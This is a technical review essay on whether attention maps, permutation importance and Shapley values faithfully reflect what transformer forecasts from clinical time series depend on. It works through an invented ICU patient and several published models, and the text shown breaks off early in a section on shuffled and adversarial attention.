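# Do attention weights, permutation importance and gradient-based Shapley values faithfully explain transformer forecasts from clinical time series?

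## Clinical forecasts and what it means to explain one faithfully

A clinical time series records one patient's measurements and treatment over time, such as heart rate and blood pressure from a bedside monitor, blood test results and drug doses. Researchers train models on these records to predict how a patient will fare. Many recent models are transformers, a family of neural networks that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer combines too many learned numbers for anyone to follow, so papers that present one often add an explanation, usually a map of the model's attention weights, a ranking of variables by permutation importance, or a plot of Shapley values. All of these assign numbers to parts of the record. The numbers may look sensible to a doctor but fail to reflect what the model's output depends on, and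 clinical data make that mistake easy to miss.

### One patient, 48 hours

Our example is an invented patient, a 67-year-old woman admitted to intensive care with pneumonia. For 48 hours, a monitor records her heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature every hour. The laboratory measures her lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, at hours 6, 18 and 41. The results are 3.8, 2.9 and 2.1 mmol/L. It also measures creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at hours 6 and 30. Seven variables over 48 hours make a grid of 336 cells. The monitor fills 240 of them and the laboratory fills five, leaving 91 empty.

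Much of the information in these 245 readings overlaps. Her heart rate is 118 at hour 20 and 116 at hour 21, and anyone who knew the first value could have guessed the second. This similarity between neighbouring values in a series is called autocorrelation. Different variables also tend to change together, as when her heart rate and breathing rate rise with her temperature. A model can therefore get nearly the same information from many different cells, and two equally accurate models may rely on different ones.

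Most transformers need a number in every cell, so the 91 empty laboratory cells have to be filled, a step known as imputation. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays. It divides time into regular intervals, keeps the last measurement in each, and carries the previous value forward into any gap. Where no previous value exists, it enters a preset "normal" one. With this method, our patient's lactate cell at hour 40 holds the 22-hour-old result from hour 18, and her cells for hours 1 to 5 hold a healthy value that nobody measured. In all, 81 of her laboratory cells are copies and 10 are presets. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) describes a variant that standardizes the data and fills the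 remaining gaps with zero, which is then the population mean, so a missing value is entered as the same number as an average one.

Harutyunyan's benchmark also gives the model a flag for each variable at each step, which marks whether the value was measured or filled in. The input has 76 numbers per step, 59 for values and 17 for flags, according to *Transfer Learning for Clinical Time Series Analysis using Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The values outnumber the 17 clinical variables because some variables are categories that need several columns. The flags carry information of their own, since a doctor who orders a lactate test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient.

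Stays also differ in length, but software that processes many patients at once requires grids of equal size. The usual solution is to pad shorter records with empty rows and apply a mask that makes the model skip them. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this in their mortality task by excluding stays under 48 hours. Their hourly tasks run from four hours after admission until discharge or death, so those records vary widely in length. An explanation that gives weight to a padded or imputed cell highlights a value that was never measured in the patient, but it may still be right about the model, which may well depend on that cell.

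### Forecasts and risk predictions

A forecast here means a prediction of a series' future values. *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical model that uses 12 hours of history to forecast vital signs over the next two hours in ten-minute steps. For laboratory values, the model uses 24 hours of history to forecast the next 24 hours in two-hour steps. Both settings produce a dozen future values for each variable, and an explanation must specify which of them it explains. Inputs that matter for forecasting heart rate ten minutes ahead may matter little for forecasting it two hours ahead.

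A risk prediction gives the probability of an event. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes it from diagnosis, in which the model helps to detect a disease that is usually already present. Harutyunyan's benchmark includes two clear examples of risk prediction. In one, the model uses the first 48 hours of data to predict whether the patient will die in hospital, as 13.23% did. In the other, it predicts at every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours, which was true of 2.06% of the hours. The benchmark also has a task named "forecasting length of stay", but the model predicts only one quantity, the time left until discharge, and no future readings. Some models fall between predicting risk and forecasting readings. The transformer in *ICare-DT* (2026) gives, for each of four vital signs, the probability that each of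 three events comes first within 48 hours: the sign crosses its average in the training data, the patient leaves the unit alive, or the patient dies.

Much of the evidence on faithful explanation concerns risk predictions. Some of it comes from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a series one step at a time, and some from electricity or traffic data. It is unclear how far each result applies to a transformer that forecasts a patient's vital signs.

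### Self-attention, step by step

A transformer first turns the record into a list of tokens, each a vector (a row of numbers). In *Attend and Diagnose*, Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017) built what they describe as the first clinical time-series model to rely on attention without recurrence. Their model makes one token per time step, using a learned transformation to combine the step's 76 numbers into a vector of 256. Our patient's record would become 48 such vectors.

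An attention layer then lets the tokens exchange information. It multiplies each token $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token meets the key of another in a dot product, which is large when the two vectors line up. The layer divides each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, because long vectors would otherwise give products so large that training stalls. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the shares weight the values:

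$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all tokens at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is $a_{ij}$. If three hours have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the weights add up to 1, one hour's weight can rise only if another's falls.

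Song and colleagues use eight parallel copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, each with its own matrices, so a 48-hour record yields eight 48-by-48 maps in every layer. A mask sets the weights on later hours to zero, so each token draws only on its own hour and earlier ones. After attention, the layer adds the original token back in (the residual connection) and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. The result is the input to the next layer. By then the token for hour 30 already contains information from earlier hours, so a second-layer weight on "hour 30" is a weight on that mixture.

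### What one weight can refer to

Suppose an attention map shows that the model gave hour 30 a weight of 0.4. The model blended the patient's creatinine, heart rate, temperature and other measurements from that hour into one vector before attention began, so the weight can't show which of them mattered. If two models had the same query and key matrices but different value matrices, one could pass on creatinine and the other temperature, yet their first-layer attention maps would be identical.

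*iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a forecasting model, warns that blending variables into time-step tokens may "result in meaningless attention maps". *Mask2Cause* (2026), a method for finding causal links between series, avoids such tokens because they make the influence of individual variables hard to isolate. Both give each variable one token covering its whole recent history. Our patient would then have seven tokens and a 7-by-7 map, which can link lactate with blood pressure but no longer separates the hours. Liu and colleagues suggest only that the map's scores can "somewhat reveal" correlations between variables, and a correlation between two inputs is different from the effect of either on the forecast.

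Tokens are coarser still in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), where each one covers an interval of 10 to 30 days and holds 39 laboratory values plus the patient's age. A weight there refers to everything in the token together. With one token per cell, a weight would refer to a single variable at a single hour, but our patient would need 336 tokens and each map would have 112,896 entries.

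The choice of token can also change how much attention contributes to a model's computation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, studied forecasting models on eight non-medical datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather. They trained small linear models (probes) to recover properties such as volatility from the vectors inside each network, and compared how much attention and the feed-forward network improved that recovery. In PatchTST, where each token covers 16 consecutive points from a single variable, the feed-forward network contributed on average 3.2 times as much of the improvement as attention did. When they trained PatchTST without attention, its forecasts came within a few percent of the full model's. In iTransformer, which uses one token per variable, attention contributed more than the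 feed-forward network. Clinical series might behave differently, but an attention map from a model like PatchTST would cover a part of the computation that the model could almost do without.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for judging explanations comes largely from natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". "Reasoning process" is vague when applied to a series of matrix multiplications. Faithfulness is easier to test if it is defined more narrowly, as the degree to which an explanation matches what the model's output actually depends on.

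An explanation can seem clinically plausible without being faithful to the model. Suppose a model gives our patient a 31% risk of death, and the heat map highlights her lactate value of 3.8 at hour 6. This makes sense to the consultant, because raised lactate is a well-known bad sign. An analyst then replaces the 3.8 and its carried-forward copies with a healthy value, leaves the "measured" flag on, and runs the model again. The risk stays at 31%. Next the analyst deletes the test altogether, which turns the flag off and fills the gap with the preset normal value, and the risk drops to 18%. The model was responding to the test having been ordered. If the hospital began to measure lactate in every new patient, predicted risks would rise across the ward, and a doctor who trusted the heat map would not know why.

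The case is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg give reasons to think that expert approval would not reveal a real one. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with what an expert would have marked as important, because a model's wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones. They even doubt that an explanation is faithful just because it helps users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlights hint at when to trust the output, though they have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

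Clinical papers still often cite agreement with medical knowledge to support their explanations. Xu and colleagues point out that a marker of heart strain received the most attention in OmniTFT's blood pressure forecasts, which fits the marker's established clinical use and is evidence that the explanation is plausible. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022), a survey, likewise treats clinical soundness as worth checking but no substitute for a formal test of an explanation's quality.

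An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore object to the habit of declaring a method unfaithful after finding one counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction such as our patient's 31%, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many patients. An accurate global ranking can still mislead about her, because a variable that hardly affects most predictions may determine hers. An average can also hide a variable that affects every patient's prediction. If the variable raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, its average effect is zero.

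### The model, the data and the patient

Readers of an importance plot may want to know what the model computes, which measurements carry information about the outcome, or what is making the patient ill. They can seldom learn all three from a single plot, and can easily confuse one with another.

Temperature may well help to predict death from pneumonia in the hospital's data, but a particular model might ignore it because heart rate and breathing rate already supply most of the same information. A faithful explanation of that model would give temperature a score near zero. A doctor who concluded from this that fever is uninformative in pneumonia would be wrong, because the score describes only what the model uses. Similarly, Kim and Kim caution that a probe shows what information someone can recover from a model's internal vectors, but does not establish that the model uses it.

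A faithful explanation also need not identify causes. *ICare-DT* gives the standard reason, which is that doctors treat the sickest patients, so a treatment can be associated with higher risk even when it lowers risk. Suppose our patient receives noradrenaline, a drug that supports blood pressure, and the model's predicted risk rises as a result. An explanation that shows the drug raising the predicted risk is faithful, but stopping the infusion because of it could kill her. Xu and colleagues sensibly warn that OmniTFT's attention weights indicate "observation priority, not causal importance", but this leaves open whether the weights are right about the model.

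The question here is whether an explanation correctly reports what the model's output depends on. Attention maps present the weights $a_{ij}$ that the network computes during prediction as measures of importance. Permutation importance measures how much the model's error rises when one input's values are shuffled across patients. Gradient-based Shapley methods estimate each input's average contribution to the prediction by measuring how the output responds to small changes in that input along paths from reference records to the patient's own.

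## How published clinical models present these explanations

Papers that introduce a clinical model often present its explanation in a figure or two with a short interpretation. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what authors claim for these figures and how they check them. The papers are selected examples, so they can't show how common any practice is. Four display weights from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model designed to be interpretable. One of those four also displays Shapley values, as does the fifth paper, which is about deaths after trauma. None reports in its main text whether altering the top-ranked inputs changes the predictions more than altering low-ranked ones, which would be a fairly direct test of faithfulness.

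### Attention in recurrent clinical models

Researchers used a clinical model's own weights as an explanation before clinical transformers existed. In *RETAIN* (2016), Choi, Bahadori and colleagues presented a recurrent model that predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at past visits. Their data covered 14 million visits by 263,000 patients.

RETAIN turns the codes from visit $j$, written $x_j$, into a vector $v_j$ by a linear transformation. Two recurrent networks then read the visits backwards, from the latest to the earliest. One network gives each visit a single weight $\alpha_j$, and these weights add up to 1. The other gives each visit a vector $\beta_j$, which rescales the entries of $v_j$ one by one, so that codes from the same visit can count differently. The model adds up the results and applies a linear final layer with weights $u$:

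$$\text{score}=u\cdot\sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j\odot v_j)+b$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $b$ is a constant. Since $v_j$ is a linear function of the codes, the score splits exactly into one contribution for each code at each visit:

$$\omega_{jk}=\alpha_j\,u\cdot(\beta_j\odot e_k)\,x_{jk}$$

where $e_k$ is the vector that the model has learned for code $k$. The contributions and the constant add up to the score, which the model then converts into a probability.

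Few attention models have such an exact formula, but this one holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, even though networks compute both from the same visits. Deleting a diagnosis from the latest visit could therefore also change the weights on every earlier visit, an effect that the diagnosis's contribution $\omega_{jk}$ leaves out.

In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events in the intensive care unit* (2019), Kaji, Zech and colleagues trained recurrent networks with attention on MIMIC-III to predict sepsis, heart attacks and the use of the antibiotic vancomycin a day ahead. They presented their attention maps as showing when each input most influenced a prediction. They were also concerned that the models seemed to favour variables that stood in for clinicians' decisions. Such a model may partly repeat what doctors already suspect, which makes it less useful to them. The hypothetical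 lactate test, whose ordering mattered more than its result, raises the same concern. But Kaji and colleagues inferred this preference from the attention maps, so the finding is only as reliable as the maps are.

### Inside the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2021). They objected that the usual methods for explaining a trained network ignore the order of time. A standard Shapley analysis, for example, treats heart rate at hour 20 and heart rate at hour 21 as unrelated features. A TFT produces weights on variables and time steps as part of every forecast. Its supporters can add that this requires neither a second model to imitate the first nor tests on artificial patients, to which the network may not respond sensibly. The network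 multiplies by these weights, so a reader who inspects them sees part of the computation.

For our pneumonia patient, a TFT would start by turning each variable at each hour into its own vector. A selection network takes all seven vectors for the hour, along with a summary $s$ of fixed facts such as her age, and produces seven positive weights that add up to 1. These are the variable-selection weights. The model then blends the variables into one vector for the hour:

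$$\tilde{x}_t=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,g_j(x_{t,j}),\qquad w_t=\mathrm{softmax}\big(h(x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,7},s)\big)$$

Here $x_{t,j}$ is the vector for variable $j$ at hour $t$, $g_j$ is a small network for that variable and $h$ is the selection network. If lactate has a weight of 0.3 at hour 41, the model multiplies lactate's processed vector by 0.3.

This is more informative than a weight on a whole hour, but it does not measure how much the forecast depends on each variable. A weight of 0.5 on a short vector can add less to the blend than a weight of 0.1 on a long one. Lactate also goes into $h$, so a change in lactate can shift the weights on heart rate and every other variable, and lactate's own weight does not include that effect. RETAIN's contributions also leave out this effect. Researchers can use data with known answers to test whether the weights still pick out the right variables.

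A TFT has separate selection networks for fixed facts, past measurements and inputs known in advance, such as the hour of the day. The weights add up to 1 within each network, so weights from different networks are not comparable. If age were the only fixed fact, its weight would be 1 even if it barely affected the forecast.

Next, a recurrent network called an LSTM processes the blended vectors hour by hour, carrying a memory forward, and the attention layer is applied to its outputs. The output for hour 41 can therefore include information from the lactate of 3.8 at hour 6 and from 40 hours of earlier heart rates. An attention weight of 0.4 on hour 41 applies to this whole summary, so changing the hour-6 lactate could change the forecast even if hour 6 had almost no attention. The TFT also has a bypass that carries the LSTM's output around the attention layer, so some of the patient's history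 can reach the forecast without passing through attention.

Lim and colleagues did fix one problem with ordinary attention maps. Averaging the maps of a standard transformer's heads mixes unlike things, because each head has its own value matrix. The heads of a TFT share one value matrix, and the layer averages their weights:

$$\text{output}=\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\Big)V$$

$A_h$ is the attention map of head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads and $V$ holds the shared values. If two heads give hour 41 weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the layer applies their average, 0.4. The averaged map therefore accurately describes that layer, but not the LSTM before it or the bypass around it.

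### Adding inputs and retraining

Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, used TFTs to forecast glucose an hour ahead in people with type 1 diabetes. One dataset had a year of sensor readings, taken every 15 minutes, from each of 29 people. The other, OhioT1DM, had eight weeks of readings, taken every five minutes, from 12 people, with their insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. The team wanted to tell users why the model made a prediction, so it displayed attention over the 96 most recent readings alongside the variable-selection weights.

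They began with glucose readings alone, then added one variable at a time and retrained. On the year-long data, the simplest models gave most attention to the start and end of the window. The paper describes the first readings as "around 6 times more relevant for the final prediction" than most of the others. That wording presents an attention weight as a measure of the readings' effect on the forecast, but the team did not test that effect by altering the readings.

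On the year-long data, the best model used glucose together with the person's identity, the hour, the day of the week, the day of the month and the month. Its root mean square error was 32% lower than the glucose-only model's, and its attention was the most even. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues suggest that even attention may go with better forecasts. But on the OhioT1DM data, the best model gave the first reading about ten times the weight it gave most readings in the middle of the window. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had not learned to use the whole sequence properly. The link between even attention and accuracy remains a guess, because there are only two datasets and their results conflict.

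The selection weights of the best year-long model are also odd, because the day of the month ranked above the glucose readings among past inputs. The team interprets this as a sign that the calendar variables helped the model learn long-term and seasonal patterns. But each person contributed only a year of data, so the month, day and hour together identify a single hour in that person's record. The team also cut the records into overlapping windows and describes a random split of each quarter into training and test data. If overlapping windows ended up in both sets, the model could have gained accuracy by recognising dates from its training data. The paper does not make clear whether this happened, and a high weight on the day of the month would be consistent with either seasonal learning or date recognition.

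Retraining can show that a variable helps prediction, at least when variables are added in a given order. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure each variable's own importance, and estimate that the 94 experiments needed to do so would take about 470 days. Even those experiments would not show whether one model's weights were faithful, because they would compare different models, which could rely on different inputs.

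In a study of mood, the displayed weights shifted between models of similar accuracy. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) followed 133 adults who were not selected for any illness. Participants rated their feelings five times a day for 14 days while their phones recorded location, calls and screen use, and TFTs then predicted the ratings. Adding places that participants had named themselves, such as leisure venues, changed the ranking of the inputs but did not significantly improve accuracy. With these places included, time at leisure places had a weight of 0.16 for negative feelings and 0.17 for positive ones in the models that used three-hour windows.

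Zhu and colleagues compared the top variables with results from linear mixed-effects models, which estimated how each phone measure, taken separately, varied with a person's mood. All the associations were weak, with standardized coefficients below 0.06. Some survived correction for multiple testing, but the one for time at leisure places did not. This comparison cannot show whether the TFT weights were right, because the mixed-effects models describe the data rather than the TFT, and a TFT can combine inputs in ways that a one-variable linear model misses. Zhu and colleagues say the weights indicate "predictive relevance, not causal effects" and offer them as a source of hypotheses.

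The best TFT predicted negative feelings with a mean absolute error of 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.66 for predicting each person's average. For positive feelings, the TFT was not significantly better than the average. The model received that average as a fixed input with its own selection network, while the charts ranked past and future inputs. A reader of the charts could easily overestimate how much the phone data contributed.

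### Switching a treatment on and off

He and Chiang (2025) came closer to testing an input they had ranked highly. In *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU*, they extended the TFT to forecast blood pressure, pulse, oxygen saturation, breathing rate and temperature together. They developed the model on 9,638 intensive care patients and validated it on another 35,286. It used almost 19 hours of history to forecast the next six hours.

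In He and Chiang's importance chart, which averages over all patients and times, medication ranks first among the time-varying inputs. They conclude that it "has the most influence over vital predictions", and note that this fits what doctors expect of pressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They describe the scores as attention weights aggregated for each input. But a TFT's attention weights apply to time steps, and its selection networks produce the weights on variables, so the chart probably shows the selection weights. They also acknowledge that a ranking over all patients may give little information about an individual patient.

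They then trained a separate model that received future pressor use as an input, and forecast blood pressure with the drugs on throughout, off throughout, or as actually given. Forecasts were higher on average with the drugs on. The text gives the average rise as 3.67, but the table lists that number as a test statistic. Another entry, 2.19, has a p-value of 0.028, which is what a test statistic of that size would give in a large sample. The numbers are almost certainly test statistics rather than differences in blood pressure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

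He and Chiang changed an input and observed the output in this experiment, so it is evidence that the second model responds to pressors. It can't confirm the ranking, because they did not change any other input this way and the chart describes a different model. The drug settings also made very little difference to accuracy, with a mean error of 7.44 for the true settings, 7.47 with the drugs always on and 7.46 with them always off. That would be surprising for the most influential input, though forecasts can shift for individual patients without much effect on the average error.

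### Rankings that stay the same under resampling

Xu and colleagues checked their explanations more thoroughly than the other teams did. The journal version of their OmniTFT paper covers eight forecasting targets and uses 13,277 admissions for development. It shows selection weights, attention over time and Shapley values, and concludes that the model "adjusts its reliance on individual features" according to the target and the patient.

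To test whether the rankings were stable, the team randomly resampled the patients 2,000 times and compared each new ranking with the original using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Across the eight targets, the correlation ranged from 0.909 to 0.985 for the selection weights, 0.750 to 0.944 for attention and 0.861 to 0.976 for Shapley values. The top ten variables by Shapley value also stayed mostly the same when the team changed the algorithm's random seed or the reference patients.

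These results are useful because a ranking that depended on which patients were in the sample would be worth little. But the trained model stayed the same throughout, and a ranking can be perfectly stable without being faithful. For example, listing the variables alphabetically would score 1 every time, regardless of how the model used them.

OmniTFT's training also shapes the weights presented as explanations. One penalty pushes the selection weights to concentrate on fewer of three broad groups of inputs. Another pushes attention to the last three time steps to rise and fall with changes in the model's internal state. Forecasts got worse when Xu and colleagues removed either penalty, although the effect of the attention penalty was not statistically significant for temperature. The penalties seem useful, but concentrated selection weights partly reflect the penalty on them, not just patterns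 the model found in the data.

To test how a model of breathing rate handles missing data, Xu and colleagues kept the model fixed and deleted the three inputs that hospitals record most often (heart rate, oxygen saturation and temperature) for 174 patients. This altered 45% of the clinical input slots, but the mean error only moved from 3.08 to 3.04 breaths per minute, well within the uncertainty. The model still received the history of breathing rate, which may have been enough. Because the inputs were chosen by how often they are recorded, the experiment did not test the explanation. That would have required deleting the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked inputs and comparing how far the forecasts moved.

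Their Shapley method, grouped permutation SHAP, is easily confused with permutation importance because of its name. It treats the whole history of a variable as one unit, adds the variables in different orders, and records how the forecast changes as each one is added. Permutation importance measures changes in the model's error instead. None of the five papers uses permutation importance to rank inputs.

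### Shapley values for a mortality model

*Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that predicts the risk of death within 30 days of an injury. The data came from 9,496 patients in the Capital Region of Denmark, of whom 3.92% died. The team used the program GradientExplainer to approximate Shapley values from the model's gradients, with 1,000 randomly chosen training patients as the reference.

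Age contributed heavily at every stage. Among the time-series measurements, the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, stood out in the first hour. By 12 hours, opioids and infusion fluids had average Shapley values of 0.056 and 0.054 per measurement, compared with 0.029 for the coma scale. Millarch and colleagues say the results support the model's clinical plausibility and give "transparency into which data streams drive risk estimation".

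Kaji and colleagues saw a model's use of clinicians' decisions as a difficulty, but Millarch and colleagues deliberately included those decisions in theirs. They argue that starting a massive transfusion is a sign of how badly hurt a patient is, and that experienced trauma doctors read it the same way. They also warn that the model's associations don't show whether a treatment helps. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't establish whether the Shapley values correctly measure the model's reliance on treatments.

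Some choices in the analysis limit what can be learned from the values. For the series data, Millarch and colleagues averaged over measured cells only. The model also has a marker for whether data are present, so the absence of a test could affect its prediction, and the averages would omit any part of that effect assigned to empty cells. The analysis used at most 500 patients, and a random sample of that size from the test group would include only about 18 deaths. They say that confirming the rankings would require analysing the full cohort and systematically removing inputs to measure the effect, which is called ablation.

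### "What" and "when"

Authors who report both Shapley values and attention need to explain how the two relate. In *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, a non-clinical paper on river flow at a Brazilian hydroelectric plant, Stefenon, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) argue that Shapley values explain what contributed to a forecast, while attention shows which time steps the model weighted most. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between selection weights and attention.

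The division does not hold even for the river model. Its input is a single series of daily flows, so the Shapley values score past days, just as the attention weights do. With several variables, a Shapley method can score every variable at every hour. Adding up the absolute values of our patient's scores within each hour would already give a profile of when her measurements mattered. The attention weights would give a second profile, and the two could disagree.

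Attention in the river model does not refer to single days either, because three convolutional layers process the series first. Each layer combines values from four neighbouring positions, so one attended position can draw on ten consecutive days. The model also passes the convolutional output directly to its final stage, alongside the attention output, so a day can affect the forecast without receiving much attention.

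Stefenon and colleagues multiply each day's Shapley value by its attention weight to get a combined influence map. For example, a day with a Shapley value of 0.8 and an attention weight of 0.01 would score 0.008, while a day with values of 0.1 and 0.3 would score 0.03. The second day would rank higher, although its Shapley value is only an eighth as large. If the first day acted mainly through the direct route, the map would rank the more important day lower.

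## What attention weights measure, and experiments that alter them

A token's contribution to a forecast depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so a weight of 0.4 on hour 41 does not mean that hour 41 supplied 40% of the forecast. Researchers have shuffled, replaced and deleted the attention weights of trained models to see whether the predictions change. Most of these experiments used text, and the most recent used a clinical forecasting model.

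### Why a weight is not a contribution

A layer might attend to two hours with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If, for simplicity, each hour's value is a single number, 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second, their contributions are 0.09 and 1.0, and the output is 1.09. The second hour supplies 92% of the output, although it receives only 10% of the attention.

Attention weights are never negative, so they also don't show the direction of an effect. If the second value were −10, the output would be −0.91, but the map would be the same. On our pneumonia patient's map, a reading that raised her predicted risk would look like one that lowered it. Real value vectors have many entries, and later parts of the network may depend on some entries and not others, so even a large contribution to one layer may barely affect the prediction.

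Tokens also compete for attention. Write $s_j$ for the score that softmax turns into the weight $a_j$, and $z$ for the layer's output. A small rise $\delta$ in $s_j$ changes the output by about

$$a_j\,(v_j-z)\,\delta$$

For the first hour, this is 0.9 × (0.1 − 1.09) × δ, or about −0.89δ. The hour's value is positive, but giving it more attention lowers the output because the second hour then gets less. As in RETAIN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a measurement's attention weight does not include the measurement's effect on the other weights.

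The map also leaves out the residual connection, which adds the original token to the attention output. If the original token were 20 in this example, the layer would pass on 21.09, and the map would describe only how the layer computed the 1.09.

After the first layer, an attention weight no longer refers to one hour's measurements alone. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients in *On Identifiability in Transformers* to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vectors inside BERT, a 12-layer language model. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrank with depth but usually remained the largest. Brunner and colleagues therefore question adding up the attention a position receives across layers, since the position may hold a different mixture of words in each.

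Transformers for time series may mix their inputs less than those for language and vision, because they can use fewer layers. *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2023) cites experiments in which three to six layers worked best for time series, compared with 12 to 128 in language and vision. But it also cites work in which researchers removed several attention heads without losing accuracy, so the model may not need a head that shows a striking pattern. The study classified mostly single-variable series. Schwenke and Atzmueller consider it unclear how to read, combine or evaluate the many attention maps in one model.

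### When different weights give the same output

Suppose three hours have values of 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle hour has the most weight in the first set and the least in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number and makes the same prediction.

Brunner and colleagues proved that every attention head has this freedom once there are enough tokens, apart from some extreme cases. Let $A$ be the attention map, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row per token, containing its value vector after the head's last linear step. The head's output is $AT$. Adding a change $\tilde A$ to the map leaves the output alone, and still gives valid weights, if

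$$\tilde A\,T=0,\qquad \tilde A\,\mathbf 1=0,\qquad A+\tilde A\ge 0$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, the second keeps each row's total at 1 ($\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones), and the third rules out negative weights. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, the two equations impose at most $d_v+1$ independent constraints on each row, so at least $n-d_v-1$ directions remain free. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, they can change at least slightly in those directions without becoming negative. They can change very little if nearly all the weight is on one token.

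Our patient's 48 hourly tokens and value vectors of length 16 give 31 free directions. The number depends heavily on the model's design. If a mask hides later hours, the token for hour 20 can attend to only 20 tokens and has just three free directions. Using one token per cell gives 336 tokens and 319 free directions. The argument no longer applies if the model uses one token per variable, because the patient then has only seven tokens.

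Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof does not account for how the head computes the weights. A matrix's rank is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If the queries and keys have length $d_k$, the matrix of scores before softmax has a rank of at most $d_k$. Many patterns that satisfy Brunner's three conditions would need a score matrix of higher rank, so the head could never produce them.

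To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews, with keys and values of length 64. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they randomly built 1,000 alternative attention patterns that left the head's output unchanged. All of these patterns needed a score matrix of rank above 64, which the head can't produce. This weakens the original argument but doesn't overturn it, because a random sample could miss a rarer pattern that the head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to be non-unique.

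Even if a head could produce only one attention pattern, part of that pattern may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues subtract this part and call the remainder *effective attention*. In BERT, whose value vectors have length 64, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts got longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at a marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not, so the peak had no effect on the output.

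Effective attention can be hard to interpret because its weights may not add up to 1 and can be negative. In the three-hour example, both patterns reduce to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which add up to 0.86. They are also proportional to the values 1, 2 and 3, so here the correction discards all information about how the head divided its attention between the hours. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative called efficient attention, which is unique but keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

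In clinical data, near-duplicate value vectors may matter more than exact algebraic equivalence. If a model gives neighbouring hours similar value vectors, attention could move from one hour to the other with almost no effect on the output. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect something similar in long texts, where words with related meanings have similar vectors.

A designer can remove the exact ambiguity with little downside, at least in text models. Bhardwaj and colleagues lengthened the value vectors to 512 dimensions and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end, which made the weights unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the standard design with the same key length.

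### Shuffled and adversarial attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights measure the importance of inputs. They reasoned that if so, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the model's predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarizes the ensuing debate and reports that most of the models involved were recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer, which are much simpler than transformers.

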